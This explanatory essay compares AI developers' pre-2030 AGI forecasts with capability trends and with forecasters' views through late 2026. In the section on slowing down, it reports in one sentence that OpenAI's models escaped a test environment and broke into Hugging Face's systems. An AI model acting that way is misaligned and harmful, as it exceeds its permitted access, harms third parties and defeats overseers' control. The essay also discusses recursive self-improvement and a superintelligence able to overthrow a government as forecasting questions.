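# Are AI capability trends through 2026 on pace for developers' pre-2030 AGI dates?

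## What the developers have promised, and by when

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed definition more exact than that, and each company that uses the term defines it differently. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have been the most specific developers about when they expect AGI. Between March 2025 and November 2026, all three companies or their leaders gave a year or range of years for AGI or something near it. Most of the dates fall in 2030 or earlier.

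People make plans based on these dates. Google DeepMind designed a safety program around the possibility of AGI by 2030, and Anthropic gave the US government its date along with advice on chips and electricity. But some of the companies are predicting different levels of capability, so an earlier date isn't necessarily a more optimistic forecast, and each date should be read with its definition.

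An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which evaluators predict the model will succeed with a given probability. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours should succeed about four times in five on tasks that take an expert three hours. The evaluation group METR publishes the best-known series of time horizon figures.

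### Google DeepMind

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. They were "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI would arrive, but their background assumptions included that it was "plausible" that developers would build it by 2030.

They had in mind "Exceptional AGI", the fourth level on a scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. A system at this level matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, a system answering a legal question is measured against the best lawyer in a hundred, not the average person.

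The case for "plausible" rests mostly on how much forecasters disagree. Shah and colleagues cited a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared the computation used in training AI with that of the human brain and arrived at a median date of 2052 for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040 and gave a 15% chance of such AI arriving by 2030. In surveys of AI researchers, the date by which they saw even odds of machines outdoing human workers at every task also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. Shah and colleagues also noted that such forecasts have a poor record. Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In a later review of 95 AI predictions, the experts' were indistinguishable from the non-experts'.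 The DeepMind researchers concluded that nobody can rule out AGI by 2030, which is a much weaker claim than predicting it.

The company's founders have since been bolder. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), an account of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* profile, reports that Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Earlier in the year he had given three to five years, though outlets disagree about the earlier figures. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test requires a dedicated experiment, so the scores published with commercial model releases won't show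 whether a system passes.

Shane Legg, another co-founder, who co-wrote the April 2025 paper, uses a less demanding definition of AGI. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have managed, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after that. On November 25, 2026, he raised his estimate to a provisional 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

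Legg and Hassabis may disagree, though their forecasts sound alike. If minimal AGI arrives during 2027 and Legg's earlier estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI still holds, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033. Hassabis expects AGI by 2029, and his definition, which calls for a new Einstein, looks much more like Legg's full AGI than minimal AGI.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's term is "powerful AI". It comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. In March 2025 the company answered a White House request for suggestions for an AI Action Plan, and in a web post about its reply Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post listed four abilities:

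- intellect that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering
- use of every interface open to a person doing digital work, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and browser
- autonomous reasoning through complex tasks over hours, days or even weeks, with requests for clarification where a capable employee would make them
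- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

The formal submission behind the post is more careful. In it, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This wording gives the early end of a range, while the post's "expect" gives the middle of one, and the dates now include all of 2027 rather than only its first months. But the submission also makes a firmer claim than the post, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before late January 2029. Of the three forecasts Anthropic gave the government on this occasion, the post's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027 is the easiest to prove wrong. It is also the one the company should be held to, since Anthropic chose it for the public summary.

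Amodei's personal definition is stricter than Anthropic's list of four abilities. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats it in full, describing a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, exceeds the most capable humans at anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

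Anthropic's website still carried the March 2025 sentence in late November 2026, but Amodei's own statements have drifted from its date. Kanchwala notes that at Davos in January 2025, Amodei said AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, so between early 2027 and early 2028. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which is the same window, but that it could also be considerably further out. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) called it likely if scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer", which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. (Scaling laws are the observed regularity that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power.) Taken literally, the June statement puts powerful AI some months after the date on the company's website. The slip is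 small, about half a year at the near end, but not trivial for a forecast that reached less than two years ahead.

The 2026 statements also carry conditions that the web post lacked. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted the central claim of Amodei's January essay: if the exponential continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. In February the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei why this should be one year away and not ten. Amodei began with what he said was the weaker of two claims, a 90% chance of the country of geniuses within ten years. He attributed the remaining 10% partly to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan and partly to tasks whose success is hard to check, like planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing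 tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. On software, where tests can quickly check the work, he expected AI to do the whole job within one or two years. His doubt about hard-to-check tasks matters for the 2027 date because Nobel-level work in most disciplines consists largely of such tasks.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has set goals for one line of work, research. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI now gives March 2028 as the date for the researcher.

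On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the intern goal met, "according to our measurements". The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher due in March 2028 is meant to work under human supervision to advance deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The main difference is that a person defines the intern's tasks, while the researcher would have to decide what to do to advance the field.

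This definition of an intern is modest. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents produced, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction. Fortune (2026), reporting the announcement, likewise attributed the result to OpenAI's own metrics. Because the same company wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, the details of what the system did are much more informative than the claim that the goal was met.

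Neither goal is AGI, since an automated AI researcher might still be very bad at running a clinic or negotiating a lease. March 2028 counts among the AGI dates only because OpenAI presents the automated researcher as a step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. If that works, general ability might follow quickly. But if research depends on scarce computing power or slow experiments, OpenAI could meet its goal on time and still be years from AGI.

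Altman has also spoken more loosely, saying on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence passes ours and begins to improve itself. In Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney objected that a trained model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, and that making a smarter one requires a new training run. They are right about a single model, but their objection does not apply to a company whose models help train their successors. Unlike the March 2028 goal, Altman's remark has no date or threshold, so nothing could show it to be late.

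### The dates side by side

| Speaker | Date of statement | Threshold | Target date | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, web post | March 2025 | Powerful AI: four abilities, including Nobel-level intellect in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Expect" |
| Anthropic, formal submission | March 2025 | The same | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "Could" |
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Exceptional AGI: 99th percentile of skilled adults, non-physical tasks | By 2030 | "Plausible", "highly uncertain" |
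| Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | Research intern: well-defined tasks under human direction | September 2026 | Goal; declared met |
| Altman, OpenAI | October 2025, restated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | Goal |
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Powerful AI, fuller definition: millions of fast copies | Early 2027 to early 2028 | "Could"; perhaps "considerably further out" |
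| Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | The same | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely", if scaling laws continue |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Expects |
| Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Minimal AGI: cognitive tasks most people typically perform | Before 2028 | 65% probability |

Anthropic has the earliest date for general ability even though it sets one of the highest bars. Legg sets a much lower bar, minimal AGI, and gives it only about a 65% chance of being met by the end of 2027. A system that met Anthropic's description of powerful AI would almost certainly count as minimal AGI too. Anyone who holds Legg's view must therefore put the chance of powerful AI below 65% by the end of 2027, and lower still by early 2027.

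### What a missed date would mean

"Plausible by 2030" can be a sound basis for planning even if AGI arrives in 2045. Preparing is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of AGI by 2030, *L* is the loss that preparing would avert in that case, and *C* is the cost of preparing. At Cotra's 15%, the loss averted has to be about seven times the cost. The harms that worry Shah and colleagues, which would damage humanity as a whole, easily meet that condition.

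Shah and colleagues at DeepMind also tried to keep *C* small. Their approach, which they call "anytime," favors safety measures that a developer can quickly add to the way it already trains and runs models. Such measures are of some use on today's systems whether or not AGI is close. The researchers acknowledge that their plan leaves out more fundamental research that might take many years to produce results, and that precautions designed on thin evidence can backfire. If AGI is twenty years away, some of that slower research will have been the better choice, but the decision to leave it out could still have been right given what they knew in 2025.

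The same feature makes the claim hard to test. If AGI has not arrived by 2031, that would not show that AGI by 2030 had been implausible in 2025. Evidence before 2031 that progress had stalled well short of the threshold could count against the claim.

The forecast in Anthropic's web post, by contrast, has a window that has already opened and, on any ordinary reading of "early 2027", closes that spring. If no system by then matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines and works unaided for weeks, the forecast will have failed by its own definition, even if such a system appears in 2028. An error of about a year would still leave Anthropic closer than most of the forecasters Shah and colleagues cited, but it would matter more to a government deciding how many power plants to approve by 2027.

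Legg's 65% falls between these cases. A forecaster who gives 65% expects to be wrong about a third of the time, so one miss would not refute the forecast, but it would still be informative. Suppose a skeptic gives minimal AGI before 2028 only a 10% chance. If the date passes without it, the skeptic will have given that outcome 90% and Legg 35%, so someone who began undecided between them should favor the skeptic by about 2.6 to 1. If minimal AGI arrives in time, the same person should favor Legg by 6.5 to 1. These odds assume that people can agree on whether it has arrived, and the terms "most people" and "typically" leave plenty of room for argument.

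### Which dates have come due

As of early December 2026, only one target date in the table has fully passed, OpenAI's September 2026 target for an AI research intern. A smaller forecast by Amodei has also come due. He told Patel that he had predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months, and that this had happened at Anthropic and many of its customers. He also called this a very weak criterion, because many people thought he had predicted that 90% of software engineers would become unnecessary, which is nowhere near true.

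Company leaders have done fairly well on shorter-term forecasts of this kind. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they said would take six months took between six and 18. If Anthropic's 22-month timeline, from March 2025 to January 2027, stretched by the same factor of one to three, powerful AI would arrive between January 2027 and September 2030. This is only a rough guide, because Todd's comparison is mostly about benchmark scores and revenue, which are easier to forecast than the arrival of powerful AI.

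A date can also slip because a developer chooses to go slower. In September 2026, Amodei described the exponential pace of AI as a "warning sign that we need to slow down", as CBS News put it in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Anthropic is unlikely to slow down alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October filing for a public share offering as making AI that improves AI its core business plan and leaving any slowdown to the industry as a whole. OpenAI paused one form of training on its newest models for about two weeks in July, after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. When OpenAI described the pause in September, it kept March 2028 as the date for its automated researcher.

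## Three views of whether progress is on schedule

Most of the developers' dates are still ahead, so whether progress is on schedule depends on what happens over the next one to four years. People who follow the field closely hold three main views. Some think AI is close to taking over AI research, which will then speed up progress enough to meet or beat the dates. Others expect progress to stay fast without that acceleration, making AGI possible by 2030 but unlikely in 2027. Still others think the popular charts of AI progress measure the wrong thing, because a model can do well on them and still be poor at real jobs.

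### On pace or ahead

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed case for early dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a leading company's AI takes over coding and then, during 2027, improves itself to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates, by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

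The argument runs through three milestones, which the project set out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025):

- An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can replace the human researchers too. A company would rather rely on such AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Of the three, this is the closest to Anthropic's "powerful AI".

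The forecasters begin with coding. They guess how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extend the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will reach it. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but AI still needs "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate, picking experiments and learning from them. Once AI has the taste of the best human researcher, it can do AI research alone, and each system then helps to build a better one.

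This argument doesn't depend on today's models being good at most jobs. Kokotajlo accepted in December 2025 that they might be far from human level at learning continually from experience and at learning from few examples. But he also thought that AI had overcome a series of supposed limits over the past decade, and he expects the remaining ones to fall quickly once AI does the research. The argument depends heavily on this last step, which has the least evidence. The project describes its own conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

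The resulting forecasts have moved a great deal, first later and then sooner.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model with less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons doubling faster than assumed |
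| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New forecasting methods, small changes |
| November 2026 | SAR (a higher bar) | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December 2025 revision put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Most of the shift came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and a smaller part came from new evidence about AI.

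Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared actual progress with the pace the scenario predicted. Overall, the numerical measures had advanced at about 65% of that pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The 80% horizon grew at almost exactly the pace of the authors' central forecast, but at only two-thirds the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

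By July 2026 they had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its quantitative ones. It predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would be merging the country's AI projects and putting great effort into acquiring computing power, but as far as the authors can tell, neither has happened. Still, progress at 75% of the predicted pace would delay the scenario by months rather than decades. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo calculated that this pace would lead to an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and that even a 60% pace would lead to one in early 2028.

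The medians had already moved earlier by then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, gave four reasons. METR had revised its set of tasks, and new models had kept up the fast trend seen since 2024. The update also shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. And Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That last change is a judgment about how capable an Automated Coder must be, and at a doubling time of four months, it alone makes the date about six months earlier.

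In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried a different starting point in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. They used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

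The forecast depends mainly on the doubling time and less on the starting value. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the Automated Coder by only about a year, while doubling every ten months instead of five delays it until early 2030. Much of the evidence for the doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up. Forecasts from time horizons and from revenue gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident.

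Three months later they moved much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was multiplying the overall pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November below 4%. All the authors now expect SAR in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down. Their simpler extrapolations put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

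In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030. By November he expected the harder milestone in 2027, so his forecast moved at least two years earlier in three months. The biggest cause was a single assessment of one company. The authors also published in a hurry and had not worked out why their earlier model was wrong. They may be right this time, but forecasts that shift by years within months should have wide error bars. Even taken at face value, the new numbers don't support Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027, because they leave TED-AI far from certain even at the end of that year.

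Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 estimate had a median of 2052, has also been surprised by the pace. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% horizon METR had reported was then just under five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter.

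Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year looked too low in less than two months. The long-run trend had pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she had added a few hours because recent progress seemed faster. Then METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after the previous record holder. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. But of METR's 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) found it hard to believe that after ten more months of such progress agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

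Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high for nearly every benchmark and far too low for AI revenue. By November 2026, she was making much the same argument as the AI Futures Project. Overall progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Better AI should speed them up further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that if this effect compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

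Others who take this possibility seriously give it lower odds. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

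### Fast but steady

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that AI will keep improving quickly but doubts that it will set off an intelligence explosion. He discussed this with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026). At any given time, a company has a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. If better AI used these much more efficiently, and each gain led to further gains, the company might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this, and gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years.

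Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but Kokotajlo's 2027 is for a different milestone, so their views are closer than the dates suggest. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra 2026) points out that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median wait. For the same event, extreme superintelligence within the next few years, Kokotajlo gives a probability of more than 50% and Erdil gives 10–20%. They do disagree, but both consider the possibility serious enough to plan for.

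Erdil still expects progress to continue. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest store for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His forecast is consistent with Google DeepMind's April 2025 position that AGI by 2030 is plausible, but much less so with Hassabis's more recent expectation of AGI by late 2029.

Steady progress doesn't necessarily mean later dates. The AI Futures Project's simplest forecast extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and still reaches SAR by the end of 2027. Anyone who expects both steady progress and a later date therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the recent rate is a temporary burst, or that AI that can do AI research will take years to become good at everything else.

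Karthik Tadepalli, who writes about AI progress, has raised doubts that bear on both possibilities. He first published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, but changed his position after a couple of weeks' thought in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as a big part of the explanation for the speed-up, but not faster growth in the computing power Anthropic spends on experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has strong reason to give them more chips to experiment with. If Anthropic did so, AI labor accounts for less of the speed-up than it seems to, and Anthropic may find it hard to keep adding chips at that rate.

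Tadepalli's other main point is that METR studied only AI research, so its findings shouldn't change anyone's view of what happens after SAR. People who expect AGI to take longer often accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They doubt that this would quickly produce an AI that is a top expert in medicine or law, because progress there depends on data that somebody has to collect outside the AI company. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't made up his mind about it. His point is a good objection to basing a 35–65% chance of TED-AI on METR's report, but not to the forecast of SAR.

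He also points to Google DeepMind's recovery as a sign that AI is not yet the main driver of progress inside AI developers. If it were, the developers with the best internal models should be pulling away from the rest. Instead Google DeepMind, which many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting among the leaders, has largely closed the gap in publicly released models. This evidence is only suggestive because, as Tadepalli concedes, Google DeepMind's internal models may still lag behind its rivals'.

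Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has published forecasts that fall between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. The earlier *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027, Anthropic's date, at around 6%.

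Someone who expects no runaway feedback could still think OpenAI will meet its March 2028 goal. The goal is an automated researcher under human supervision, which is less demanding than SAR, which makes human researchers unnecessary.

### The charts measure the wrong thing

Evaluators usually build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Scoring this way costs little and is consistent, but it favors tidy, well-defined work. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks this selection has misled almost everyone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared benchmark charts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI in their own work. He found that the real research tasks AI can reliably complete are far shorter than the charts imply, and he thinks the gap is growing.

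Naam says that forecasters did their best before such data existed, that many of their predictions have been remarkably accurate, and that METR is already working on the problem. He had argued against recursive self-improvement in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), and METR's November assessment of Anthropic did not persuade him. He objects that Anthropic made METR withhold the most convincing evidence. This objection is fair, but it also limits his own case, because the strongest claims of acceleration concern Anthropic and his data come from two other companies.

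Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object on broader grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they proposed that people think of AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate species or an autonomous superintelligence. Their view allows that AI may transform the world, as both of those did, but holds that its effects will come as people and institutions learn to use it. Because this is a thesis about how technology takes effect, one weak or strong model does little to change the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) therefore warned, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, about people who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them.

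Narayanan still holds the thesis. In July 2026 he told a machine learning conference that the framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). He takes that possibility seriously, but says no milestone a company might reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

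Narayanan explained why in a later note on Anthropic's chart of the share of its research that AI now leads. He argues that a company can hand tasks to AI without automating the whole process they belong to, automate a process without making faster progress, and make faster progress without that progress becoming explosive.

Narayanan's precedent is software. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, they ship only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in other fields. Once people understand work well enough to specify it as a task, they can give it to AI, but humans still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to spell out. He also suspects that if all researchers use the same few models, their ideas may become more alike, so individual researchers could produce more while the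 field as a whole slows down.

Narayanan's group has found that agents doing open-ended research lack creativity and judgment, but he doesn't rest this case on that finding because developers may soon fix the problem. This makes his position stronger than the usual list of things AI can't do, but less useful for judging the developers' dates. If a company built something in 2027 that met Legg's definition of minimal AGI, it wouldn't contradict Narayanan, who would expect the economy to look much the same the following year. Naam, by contrast, says the abilities themselves are further off. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspected that many people who aren't alarmed about AI hold something like Narayanan's view, expecting AGI soon and large changes to the physical world much later.

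Dwarkesh Patel has been the best-known advocate of a more specific objection, that models can't learn on the job. An employee who is mediocre in the first week may be excellent after six months of learning the company's habits and correcting mistakes. Patel argued for a year and a half that without this ability models can't do most white-collar work, however well they score. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027.

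Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In about two years, AI went from struggling with high-school competition problems to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest open questions in the subject. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions or found new fields. Patel accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He thinks AI research needs them even less, since mathematicians want to understand things, while an AI company mostly wants a training method that works better and can test whether it has one.

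Yet Patel hasn't given up his original objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he now claims that AI doesn't have to learn on the job to automate AI research, and that automated research will then produce AI that can learn this way. He imagines automated research making as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

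A commenter, Cindy Wu, replied that this skips the hard part, because much of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He is clearly right about text prediction, which developers have used for years. It is less clear whether such measures are enough to make a system competent at a messy job, and his forecast depends on it.

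### Where the three views part

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits each claim about superintelligence into a claim about where AI is heading and a claim about how fast it will get there. Few of the people discussed here deny that AI will do more of the work of building AI. They disagree mostly about speed, and that disagreement comes down to four questions.

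One point of disagreement is whether the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling at the same rate. The AI Futures Project thinks the doubling may speed up, since an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. Cotra suspects that task length will stop making sense as a measure. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long project, and most year-long projects are bundles of shorter ones. If every long project could be fully divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a large project well may take months. Naam could accept every data point on the chart and still deny that the chart describes real work.

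A second question is whether success on tasks that can be checked quickly carries over to work that requires judgment. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. If reliability is the main problem, developers may be able to work on it as they have worked on other weaknesses, but Narayanan's human bottleneck could last much longer if the problem is that nobody can define success exactly.

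The widest disagreement is over whether AI speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The coming year should provide evidence. If the feedback is as strong as Kokotajlo thinks, progress should keep accelerating through 2027. If Erdil is right, progress may settle at a new pace or slow again as ideas get harder to find. Steady progress at twice the old rate would still be fast enough to worry about, but it would be evidence against an intelligence explosion.

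Finally, progress at this pace depends on continued spending. Developers have improved their models partly by buying more chips and hiring more people, and limits on chip production, energy or investors' patience could slow both. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff in their February grading, the period in which they expected AI to go from full coding automation to superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. A delay of that size would still be consistent with "plausible by 2030", but developers would miss most of the earlier dates. It would matter most to those who expect steady progress, because they don't count on AI labor to make up for a shortage of chips.

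## Which trends each date depends on

Powerful AI by early 2027 requires much faster progress than AGI by 2030. Working backward from each date gives a rough idea of how fast AI must improve to meet it, and what else must happen.

### Google DeepMind's premises

Shah and colleagues based their safety plan on five assumptions about how AI will develop. One is that the timing is uncertain. The other four concern the course of progress, and some of them matter much more for the early dates than for 2030.

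All the dates depend on the current approach continuing to work, with developers training learning systems on more data, with more computing power and better algorithms. The DeepMind researchers knew of no mature alternative, and a new one would have about three years at most to catch up. The computing power behind the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. They judged that this growth could plausibly last until 2030, based on a study of electricity, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a large network. A single training run could then use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. They also expected algorithms to keep improving at their historical rate, which halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months.

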